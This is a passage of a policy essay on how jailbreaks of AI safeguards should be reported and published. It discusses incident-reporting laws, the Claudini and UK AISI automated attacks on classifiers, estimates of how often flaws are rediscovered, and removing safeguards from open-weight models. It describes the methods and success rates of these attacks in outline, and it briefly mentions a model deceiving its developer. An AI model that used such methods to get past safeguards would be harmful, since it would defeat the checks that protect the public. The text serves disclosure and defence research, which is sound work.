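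Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and note that it also depends on developers choosing to cooperate. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the project leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### The US government's clearinghouse

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury Secretary to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, after consulting bodies including the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, which take part voluntarily, to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find and distribute patches, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

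The result, called Gold Eagle, had already begun to take in and prioritise reports when it launched, according to the White House (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle passes flaws to vendors through VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that hosts CERT/CC. Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

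Gold Eagle is designed to handle the software flaws that AI hacking finds. If a jailbroken model found a new flaw in a bank's software, the flaw would clearly be in scope, but the jailbreak itself might not be. Officials could accept jailbreaks without changing much of the system, because VINCE already connects finders with several vendors at once. But they would need people who can judge how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and a way to handle flaws that have no patch to distribute.

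Finders may also be wary of reporting to the government, because the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. A researcher who used one model to break another's safeguards would probably not fit that description, but might not want to risk prosecution. After the recall of Fable 5, a developer might also worry that a report to the government would lead to another shutdown. An independent clearinghouse could share its findings with officials without the finder or the vendor having to deal with them directly.

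### Does the law require a report?

Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report serious AI incidents. These laws normally wouldn't cover a jailbreak that a rival found in a test, because they mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, and they make the model's own developer responsible for reporting.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four types of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; deaths or injuries after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights; deaths or injuries after the developer loses control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer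 in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A rival that breaks a model's safeguards in a test and reports it privately has caused none of these.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than the final law. It included critical failures of a model's technical controls, and unauthorised use of the model, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well have qualified. The governor then negotiated changes, and the final version largely follows California's definitions.

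The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include incidents that lead, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, among other things. One death in an attack planned with a jailbroken model could be enough, which is a lower threshold than California's. A test that hurts nobody would not count. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must also update the safety report they give regulators if new evidence seriously undermines their reasons for calling a model's risks acceptable. A universal jailbreak might do that, whether a rival or a student found it.

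If a Google engineer found a universal jailbreak of Claude, none of these laws would require Google to tell Anthropic or any government. FLARE-AI wouldn't require it either, since Longpre and colleagues designed it to coordinate voluntary reports, not to meet regulators' requirements. The closest thing to a reporting duty is the promise Anthropic made, when Fable 5 returned, to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks.

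The law may discourage a developer from answering a rival's warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who worry that companies avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them for negligence. Nobody has shown that this explains any particular failure to reply, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a safety team being overworked. But ignoring a credible report also carries a legal risk, because the finder keeps a copy of the email, which could show that the developer was warned. A duty to log and acknowledge reports of universal jailbreaks would remove whatever advantage a company now gets from not replying.

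## Should attack code be published?

A researcher who has reported a jailbreak still has to decide what to publish. In computer security, the finder normally publishes full technical details once the embargo ends, but people who break AI safeguards have no settled custom. The decision matters more when the attack is automated, because anyone who has the program can make a new jailbreak after the developer blocks the first.

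### Four levels of release

The most open choice is to release the attack code and working examples. A more cautious researcher can describe the method but keep the code private, or publish only the results, such as how often the attack succeeded. The most closed choice is to send the developer a private report and publish nothing.

| Release | What defenders and critics gain | What attackers gain |
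|---|---|---|
| Code and working examples | Anyone can check the claim and test other systems | A tool that takes little skill to use |
| Method without code | Other developers can look for the same weakness | A head start, if they can rebuild the attack |
| Results only | Customers and regulators can compare products | News that an attack is possible, and on which model |
| Private report only | The target developer can repair the safeguard | Nothing, unless the report leaks |

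One intermediate option is to publish the results and share the rest with researchers who ask, as Hagendorff and colleagues have done. This lets critics check the work without giving everyone access, provided someone verifies who is asking.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it. A published idea mainly helps strong researchers who had not quite reached it themselves, while published code mainly helps weaker ones, because an expert could write the code from the description. Withholding code therefore does little to stop a government's hackers, but may stop many less capable people.

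### The 2023 release

The best-known early release of automated attack code came in July 2023. A team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had developed jailbreaks on open-weight models, and some of these jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The team told the companies first, then published the method, the code and some examples. It argued that the technique was simple and resembled earlier published work, and that any dedicated team that wanted harmful output could work it out.

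The companies could block the printed examples, but the code could generate more. Researchers quickly started using the code. A 2026 study collected 33 attack methods for comparison, including the original and 11 others with versions of its name. Some of those researchers were testing defences, so the release helped defenders as well.

The 2023 code was less useful against the best hosted systems. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, point out that many automated attacks, including the 2023 one, use information about the target that a hosted classifier doesn't reveal. They knew of no earlier automated attack that had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's classifiers. There also seems to be no public case of someone using the 2023 code to cause serious harm, though misuse of a private copy of a model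 would be hard to detect.

### Two decisions in 2026

#### Releasing everything

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used commercial AI agents to develop attacks on two open-weight defences. These attacks raised the best success rate from under 50% to as much as 80% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and from 82% to 100% against Meta's SecAlign. The researchers released the attacks, the code and the instructions they had given the agents, so readers can repeat the study or use an agent to attack a different model.

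They acknowledge that malicious people could use the work but see limited potential for high-risk misuse. They write that the attacks are not much stronger than earlier ones and work only for someone who has the target's weights. They also believe in open security research, arguing that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so publishing helps people build defences and keeping quiet helps only "the attackers who would find them anyway".

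They also want the code published because they think nobody should believe a new defence is robust until it has survived attacks developed by AI agents in this way. A university group can't easily meet that standard if only large companies and governments have good attack tools. Davies and colleagues, who withheld their own code, share part of this concern and warn that weak attacks can give defenders false confidence.

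The *Claudini* paper doesn't mention any advance notice to OpenAI or Meta, though the team may have given it. Notice would have achieved less here than with a hosted product, because neither company can fix copies that people have already downloaded. But the companies could have prepared updated versions, or warned businesses that rely on the models, before the attacks were published.

#### Publishing the method without the code

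UK AISI, where Davies works, developed an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from biological misuse. It told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing in February 2026. Both replicated the attack with the institute's help and, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, developed measures against it.

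The institute published the main idea and the success rates but withheld the code, some details of the method, and the jailbreaks that worked on the two companies' products. The paper does print one jailbreak, which the team developed against a simple test classifier. The attack cost only $330 to run against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's, so the price would deter few people. Developing it took months of research, which releasing the code would have let others skip.

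Davies and colleagues also tested whether omitting details made the attack harder to reproduce. They watched experienced research engineers try to build it from the public paper, and concluded that this still required substantial research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks, even with the institute's help. Few researchers who withhold details seem to run such a test, though it is much better evidence than their own guesses about what a stranger could work out.

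The paper gives three reasons for publishing at all. First, the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it and many kinds of defenders need to know about it. Second, the idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something like it. Third, the findings suggest a practical improvement: monitoring patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. Developing the attack triggers a huge number of blocks, and the institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary customer's account would probably have been banned.

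The third reason is the strongest because it identifies something defenders can do. The first could equally support secrecy, since a warning is less useful when nobody can fix the problem. The first reason also raises the question of who should have been warned during the embargo. If the weakness affects classifiers in general, other developers needed warning too, but the paper mentions notifying only the companies whose systems the team had tested.

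Withholding code normally makes a finding harder to check, but here the two companies partly made up for that. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the bar for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, and a developer's confirmation that someone has broken its product is fairly convincing.

Both teams argue that capable attackers would discover these methods anyway. Panfilov and colleagues use this to justify releasing everything, while UK AISI uses it to justify releasing only the idea. UK AISI's position is easier to defend, because far more people could run finished code than could have come up with the idea themselves.

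### Would somebody else find it anyway?

The argument that a flaw exists anyway depends on how soon another person will find it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that other people find the flaw at an average rate of *r* times a month and that the fix takes *t* months. Divide the wait into many short moments, each with the same small chance of a discovery. The chance that every moment passes without one is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that somebody else has the flaw before the fix is therefore:

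1 − e^(−rt)

The rates in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for jailbreaks. Six weeks is the minimum notice that UK AISI gave.

| Rate of rediscovery | 1 month to fix | 6 weeks | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a month | 5% | 7% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.5 a month | 39% | 50% | 78% | Over 99% |

At the lower rate, a three-month embargo has an 86% chance of keeping the flaw secret until it is fixed, and publishing early would remove that protection. At the higher rate, the flaw probably won't stay secret for the full three months.

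Publication can still do harm even when the chance of rediscovery is 78%. At that rate, an average of 1.5 other people find the flaw within three months, whereas publication gives it to everyone who can read the paper. Releasing the code would be harmless only if all of them would have found the flaw anyway. Some finders will also be honest. If only one in ten is malicious, the rate of malicious rediscovery is 0.05 a month again, and the chance that a malicious finder gets the flaw within three months is back to 14%.

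#### If AI speeds up discovery

The formula multiplies the rediscovery rate by the repair time, so if AI makes rediscovery ten times faster, the developer has to repair ten times faster to keep the risk the same. A developer that could once take three months would have about nine days. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the government's order. At 0.5 discoveries a month, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 18 days is about 26%.

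*Claudini* contains a little evidence that AI raises the rate of independent discovery. In separate runs, Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same attack algorithm with different settings. Both models had the same task and the same collection of earlier attacks, so this was not a fair test of independent discovery. However, two strangers could also download the same papers and rent the same models.

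A higher rate is a good argument for shorter embargoes and faster repairs. Warning other developers whose models may have the same weakness also becomes more urgent. But a higher rate is a much weaker argument for publishing code before the repair, because a private report can usually give the developer everything it needs.

Publication can still help if it makes the developer act sooner. If the threat of publishing cuts the repair time from three months to one, the chance of rediscovery at the higher rate falls from 78% to 39%. This is why software researchers set deadlines. But a researcher who publishes on the first day can no longer use the threat to speed up the repair.

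#### If there is no fix

If the flaw is never fixed, the chance that somebody else finds it approaches 100% as *t* grows, for any discovery rate above zero. Secrecy can then only delay the attack. There is an even chance that somebody else will find the flaw within about 14 months at a rate of 0.05 discoveries a month, or within about six weeks at 0.5 a month.

A fourteen-month delay can be useful if the developer spends it building another layer of defence or replacing the model. Six weeks may be enough to set up monitoring. If nothing useful will happen during the delay, the researcher has less reason to keep the flaw's existence secret, because the public should know that it is relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. This still doesn't justify releasing the code, because the code doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the product.

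#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that nobody else knows about the flaw at the start of the period, which may be wrong for a model that thousands of people have been attacking for months. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, that discoveries are independent, and that the fix works completely on the day it arrives.

It is doubtful that researchers find the same attacks independently, because they read the same papers and follow the same news. When someone announces that they have broken a famous safeguard, others learn that the work is worth attempting, so even publishing only the results can raise the rate of rediscovery. A bug bounty can also raise it, because it invites many people to look in one place at once. A fix for a jailbreak may block the reported wording but leave close variants working, in which case the flaw should still count as unfixed.

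### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software researchers have tried to measure rediscovery, and two studies from 2017 got quite different results.

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 attack programs from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. The programs exploited flaws that had no public fix when the collection's owners acquired them. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before becoming public, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk within the first 90 days is under 1%.

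Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often different people reported the same flaw to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. These figures correct the paper's first version, which mistakenly included some duplicates that Google's own testing software generated, as well as repeat reports from the same person.

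The two studies examined different sets of flaws. RAND's came from skilled people who hunted for flaws that could support a working attack and then kept them secret. Herr and colleagues used reports of flaws in some of the world's most closely examined software, and many of those flaws may have been easier to find. Both studies probably undercount discoveries, because a criminal or spy who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. Lawfare raised this problem with the RAND study, which measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival government had secretly found them.

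A constant rate doesn't fit either study's data well. If people had kept finding RAND's flaws at 5.7% a year, about 56% would have been public after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports only 40%. The mismatch is greater for Chrome, where 6.9% of the flaws had a duplicate report within a month. At that pace, 58% would have had one within a year, but only 10.2% did.

One likely explanation is that people rediscover easy-to-find flaws almost at once, while harder ones can stay hidden for years. Some of the drop is also an artefact, because people stop reporting a flaw once the patch is out. An average is therefore a poor guide to a particular jailbreak. If a flaw took an afternoon to find, someone else may well find it this week, but one that took a government team months could stay hidden much longer.

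This makes UK AISI's second reason for publishing somewhat uncertain. A method that needed months of work looks more like the flaws in RAND's collection than like an easy Chrome bug, even if the basic idea seems natural in hindsight. But the leading chatbots are more like Chrome in that thousands of people attack them. In 2023, for example, the Google researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data and other people noticed its odd behaviour within weeks of each other.

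Both studies also predate AI agents that can search for flaws, so their figures are best treated as a lower limit for software in 2026. They support the cautious conclusion that most flaws in the past stayed secret for the few months a vendor needed to fix them, so the claim that attackers would have found them anyway was usually false over those months.

### Do attackers use what researchers publish?

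Attackers do use public tools. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack code that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but the code still worked on computers whose owners had not installed it. In May, hackers used the code in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. If they were right, even a state's hackers saved effort by using somebody else's code.

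In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, found a similar pattern in 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. After disclosure, attacks using these flaws increased, in some cases as much as 100,000-fold. The study is an imperfect measure of the harm from publishing code, because it looked at public knowledge of a flaw, with or without code, and attackers were already interested in all 18.

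In 2020 the security researcher Paul Litvak searched real malware for code from 129 open-source hacking tools. He found that both criminals and government hackers had borrowed from the tools, but rarely adopted those that took more understanding to use. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone and suggests that a finished, easy-to-use tool does more harm than a difficult one built on the same idea.

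Skilled attackers can do without published code. Ablon and Bogart found that exploit developers who had an exploitable flaw to work with took a median of 22 days to write a fully working attack. Withholding the code delays a team like that by about three weeks, but it may entirely prevent an attack by someone who could never have written the code.

AI narrows the gap between publishing a description of an attack and publishing its code, because an unskilled attacker can ask a model to turn the description into a program. The Decoder described a case in which AI turned a software patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. UK AISI used experienced engineers to test whether the details it withheld would prevent replication, but a stronger AI agent might get a different result. Researchers who rely on withholding details would therefore need to repeat the test as models improve, ideally with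 agents that an attacker could rent.

The lesson of WannaCry applies only partly to hosted AI models, because their users have no patch to install. Once the developer has fully fixed the flaw, releasing the attack code would do the developer little harm. Attackers could still use the code against competitors that have not fixed the flaw, or against open-weight models.

### Why publication may be riskier in AI than in software

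Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the full version, worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to study the actual model, and that secrecy was a poor form of security. Two master's students published a copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

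Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work in software because of particular facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Finding a software flaw is also normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers are more likely to know about the flaw already. The conclusion may be different where these facts don't hold.

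In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple fix short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the habits of his own field, where flaws are easier to repair than they are in locks.

Much misuse of AI resembles the master key in this respect. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it might mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security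 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, which could still outweigh the harm.

#### Applying the argument to safeguards

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research that people could use to harm society. They did not discuss jailbreaks, and their argument applies only partly to them. A developer can change a hosted safeguard centrally, much like a website, which Shevlane and Dafoe count among the easiest things to repair.

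Blocking one attack technique may leave the underlying weakness in place, and the people at risk have no update to install. Both are reasons to give developers the full details of an attack privately rather than publish them.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse, which researchers often give for publishing, that their paper adds little to what is already in print or that another group will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons like this, the whole field publishes and nobody is responsible. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Researchers may still consider the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves, but they should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable.

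Panfilov and colleagues defend releasing *Claudini* partly on the ground that its attacks are not a step change. There is a serious objection to this part of their case. Their agents mostly combined ideas from the 33 published methods they had been given, and did significantly worse without that collection. Each of those methods may have seemed a small addition when it came out, but together they enabled an AI agent to develop attacks that beat them all.

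The same collection let researchers show that the two defences were weaker than they had appeared in earlier tests, so keeping it private would have been a loss to the field. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can favour defenders by putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing those, while sharing riskier material only with other scientists. For example, a team with a powerful attack could keep the code private and run it on defences that others submit. This would give small research groups a demanding test without giving attackers the code. The team would have to pay for the computing and decide whose defences to test, and developers would have to trust it with unreleased defences.

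## What changes when the target's weights are public?

The developer of an open-weight model can fix only the copies on its own servers and the models it releases later. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* warns that once somebody shares a working jailbreak for such a model, people can keep misusing the model indefinitely.

People who hold the weights can also try to remove a model's safeguards unseen and without asking permission, even if the model strongly resists jailbreaks. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards were potentially stronger against jailbreaks than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

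A developer learns little from a report that someone has removed its open-weight model's safeguards, because it should have expected that to happen. A report on what the altered model can do is more useful. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) recommends that whenever outsiders can retrain a model, its developer should test it as if it had no safeguards and judge the risk of release on that basis.

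### What advance notice can still do

Notifying the developer is most valuable before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi models on its own servers first and publishes the weights about a week and a half later. In between, it can still change the model or delay the release. Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers on 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write attack code. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot released the weights as promised. To influence such a release, a tester would have to report within days, and the developer would have to be willing to delay it.

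After the weights are released, a private report can still help the developer improve the next model. It can also help companies that host open-weight models. They control their own servers, so they can add classifiers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

But the developer has to know who the hosts are. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 helps with this by requiring companies that sell access to models, and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement. Interconnected says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds that threshold. The purpose looks commercial, but the rule should give Moonshot a list of its largest hosts. Moonshot could then warn them about a jailbreak, or make basic safeguards a condition of the agreement. A company that runs the model only for its own staff doesn't have to sign, so Moonshot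 may never learn that the company is using it.

Companies that build products on an open-weight model can also act on a warning, for example by switching to another model. But nobody has a full list of these companies, so most of them will only hear of a problem when somebody publishes it. The embargo can't last until the developer has repaired every copy, because that will never happen. A more practical rule would give the main hosts a few weeks to add defences, and then the finder would publish the result and a warning but not the technique.

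Open-weight models lag behind closed models at hacking, which gives defenders a different kind of warning, but the lag has shrunk. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it at six to ten months for most of 2025, and the institute's July 2026 estimate was four to seven months.

### What the licences forbid

Some developers have made safeguard removal a breach of their licence. Meta releases its Llama models under its own licence and a use policy, and the policy for Llama 4 forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The clause has no exception for research, so on its face an academic who removes the safeguards to study them is in breach. Google had a comparable rule for its Gemma models up to Gemma 3.

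Newer American releases have mostly dropped these rules. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone alter and republish the models. Google chose the same licence for Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta followed in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

| Model | Licence | Rule on removing safeguards |
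|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Meta's own | Forbidden |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Google's own | Users may not try to get around safety filters |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | None, but use must be lawful |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | None, but use must be lawful |

Moonshot's licence expressly allows people to retrain or otherwise modify Kimi K3. Its other conditions protect Moonshot's income and publicity. For example, a product with more than 100 million monthly users has to display the model's name prominently.

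No developer seems to have publicly enforced one of these clauses against someone who removed a model's safeguards. People have posted altered copies of Llama and Gemma models on public sites for years, often with "uncensored" in the name. Meta has defended its rights in other circumstances, as in March 2023, when it got GitHub to take down a tool for downloading the leaked weights of the first Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on a Llama model. Meta said its policy didn't allow this, but it had no way to take the model back.

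Like a ban on testing hosted models, a ban on safeguard removal probably deters honest researchers more than criminals, so dropping it would reduce safety only slightly. A clause aimed at hosts might achieve more, because a cloud company that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed has customers and revenue to lose, and the developer can find it. Some hosts currently make customers responsible for complying with the licences of hosted models, as Databricks does in its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*.

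### Who tests open-weight models, and why

CAISI has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that the most resistant of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when attacked, compared with 8% for American models. That November it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the disclosure of security flaws.

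UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. In a simulated attack on a company network, though, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it gained full control of its target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

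Companies test each other's open-weight models too. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that they had removed the safeguards of 15 such models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The share of harmful requests that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered rose from 13% to 93%. Microsoft concluded that businesses that customise open-weight models should test them afterwards for safety as well as performance. Microsoft sells services to such businesses and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely that it was trying to discredit a rival.

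In August 2025, OpenAI offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding unknown flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It said it would publish a report and a test dataset based on the confirmed findings. This was much more open than its biological bounty, which makes sense because keeping flaws secret protects less when nobody can repair the downloaded copies, and public test data could help every developer with its next model.

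OpenAI had also done roughly what Murphy and colleagues recommend. Before releasing gpt-oss, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The company reported that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. This result is more informative than a refusal rate, though OpenAI set the threshold and ran the test itself.

### Safety warning or sales argument?

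Closed developers gain customers when people distrust open-weight models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) contrasts a "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless" open one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

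The American government has its own reasons to criticise Chinese models. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate them for agreement with Communist Party talking points. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to advise against buying foreign AI, saying they showed that relying on it was "dangerous and shortsighted". An article in Just Security proposes American testing standards that would cover both resistance to jailbreaks and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. No Chinese model would come close to meeting them at present, and a buyer who saw only that a model had failed wouldn't know whether it was dangerous or just politically slanted.

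There is also evidence that these tests are not merely political. CAISI's first DeepSeek report compared Chinese open-weight models with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as well as with closed American models. CAISI credited GLM-5.2 for its resistance to jailbreaks. It also found Kimi K3 well behind American models at hacking, which makes it sound less alarming as well as less impressive. Lutnick's department has been at least as hard on an American company, since it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

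#### The reply from the open-weight side

Supporters of open weights point out that closed models fail too. Murphy and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model alongside closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could retrain. All four refused almost every harmful request at first, but the attack raised each model's harmfulness score from 6% or less to above 80%. FAR.AI's later comparison also found cheap universal jailbreaks of closed models from Google and xAI. But Murphy and colleagues say a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped their attack. The closed developers could have added that filter but hadn't, while DeepSeek could not have added one to copies on other people's computers.

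Open-weight models let organisations keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and study how to make AI safer, as UK AISI notes. Moonshot argues that open weights also let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Honest users also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. A hospital or a small country that runs its own copy can keep using it, whereas all of Anthropic's Fable 5 customers lost the model the same evening the company had to withdraw it in June 2026.

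The open side has commercial motives too. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay making the company's case for open models. Fortune (2026) noted that the change might be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg also argued that American developers are at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, for instance in training data, and that policy should reduce those barriers, which would benefit Meta.

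A tester's motive matters less with open-weight models than with closed ones, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the test. A biased tester would struggle to get away with false results, but could still choose which models to test and what to compare them with. The best protection is to run the same tests on every country's open-weight models, including American ones, and to publish separate figures for jailbreaks, safeguard removal and what the model can do afterwards. A standard that failed every model whose safeguards can be removed would probably exclude gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer along with Kimi.

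The open side's other main argument is that the extra harm is small because attackers have plenty of other tools. That was more convincing when open-weight models were much weaker. UK AISI reported on 8 December 2026 that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. In June the US government considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to restrict, and less than five months later Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download.

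### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data. Such filtering is an old idea. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that OpenAI reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic material in GPT-4's training data.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding skills, and said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, it reported that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures,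 a decision Maier calls unusually frank for a model launch (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. General improvements in coding added much more hacking ability than the filtering removed. By Moonshot's count, the released model still trailed an open-weight rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. That would mean it hadn't advanced the frontier for open-weight models. But on UK AISI's simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Moonshot can still say that it kept its promise if "absolute frontier" includes the best closed models.

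Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter from training data, because knowing how programs work often reveals how they break. Filtering looks more promising for biological weapons, because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in a project involving the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained small models without text related to biological threats. The models still lacked that knowledge after a lot of further training meant to restore it, and their other abilities didn't suffer noticeably. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering doesn't stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

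The cuts Moonshot described for Kimi K3.1 Pro concerned hacking. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for FAR.AI on chemical, biological and cyber requests, and published their results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* five days after the weights were due. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack. Those figures don't show how useful its biological answers would be to an attacker, which a developer would need to know before deciding what to filter.

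Unlike classifiers, filtering can't be relaxed for trusted users. A developer that keeps its weights private can loosen its safeguards for a hospital's security team after verifying who they are. Data that Moonshot left out of training is missing for everyone, including the owners of neglected old software whom Moonshot hopes open weights will help.

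## Should an AI model agree to attack another model's safeguards?

People who download an open-weight model can use it to attack any target. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse such work, block the requests with a classifier, or help only certain customers. Large developers have published little about which of these they would do when the target is another company's AI. They seem to have written most of their rules with their own safeguards or ordinary hacking in mind.

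### What the rules cover

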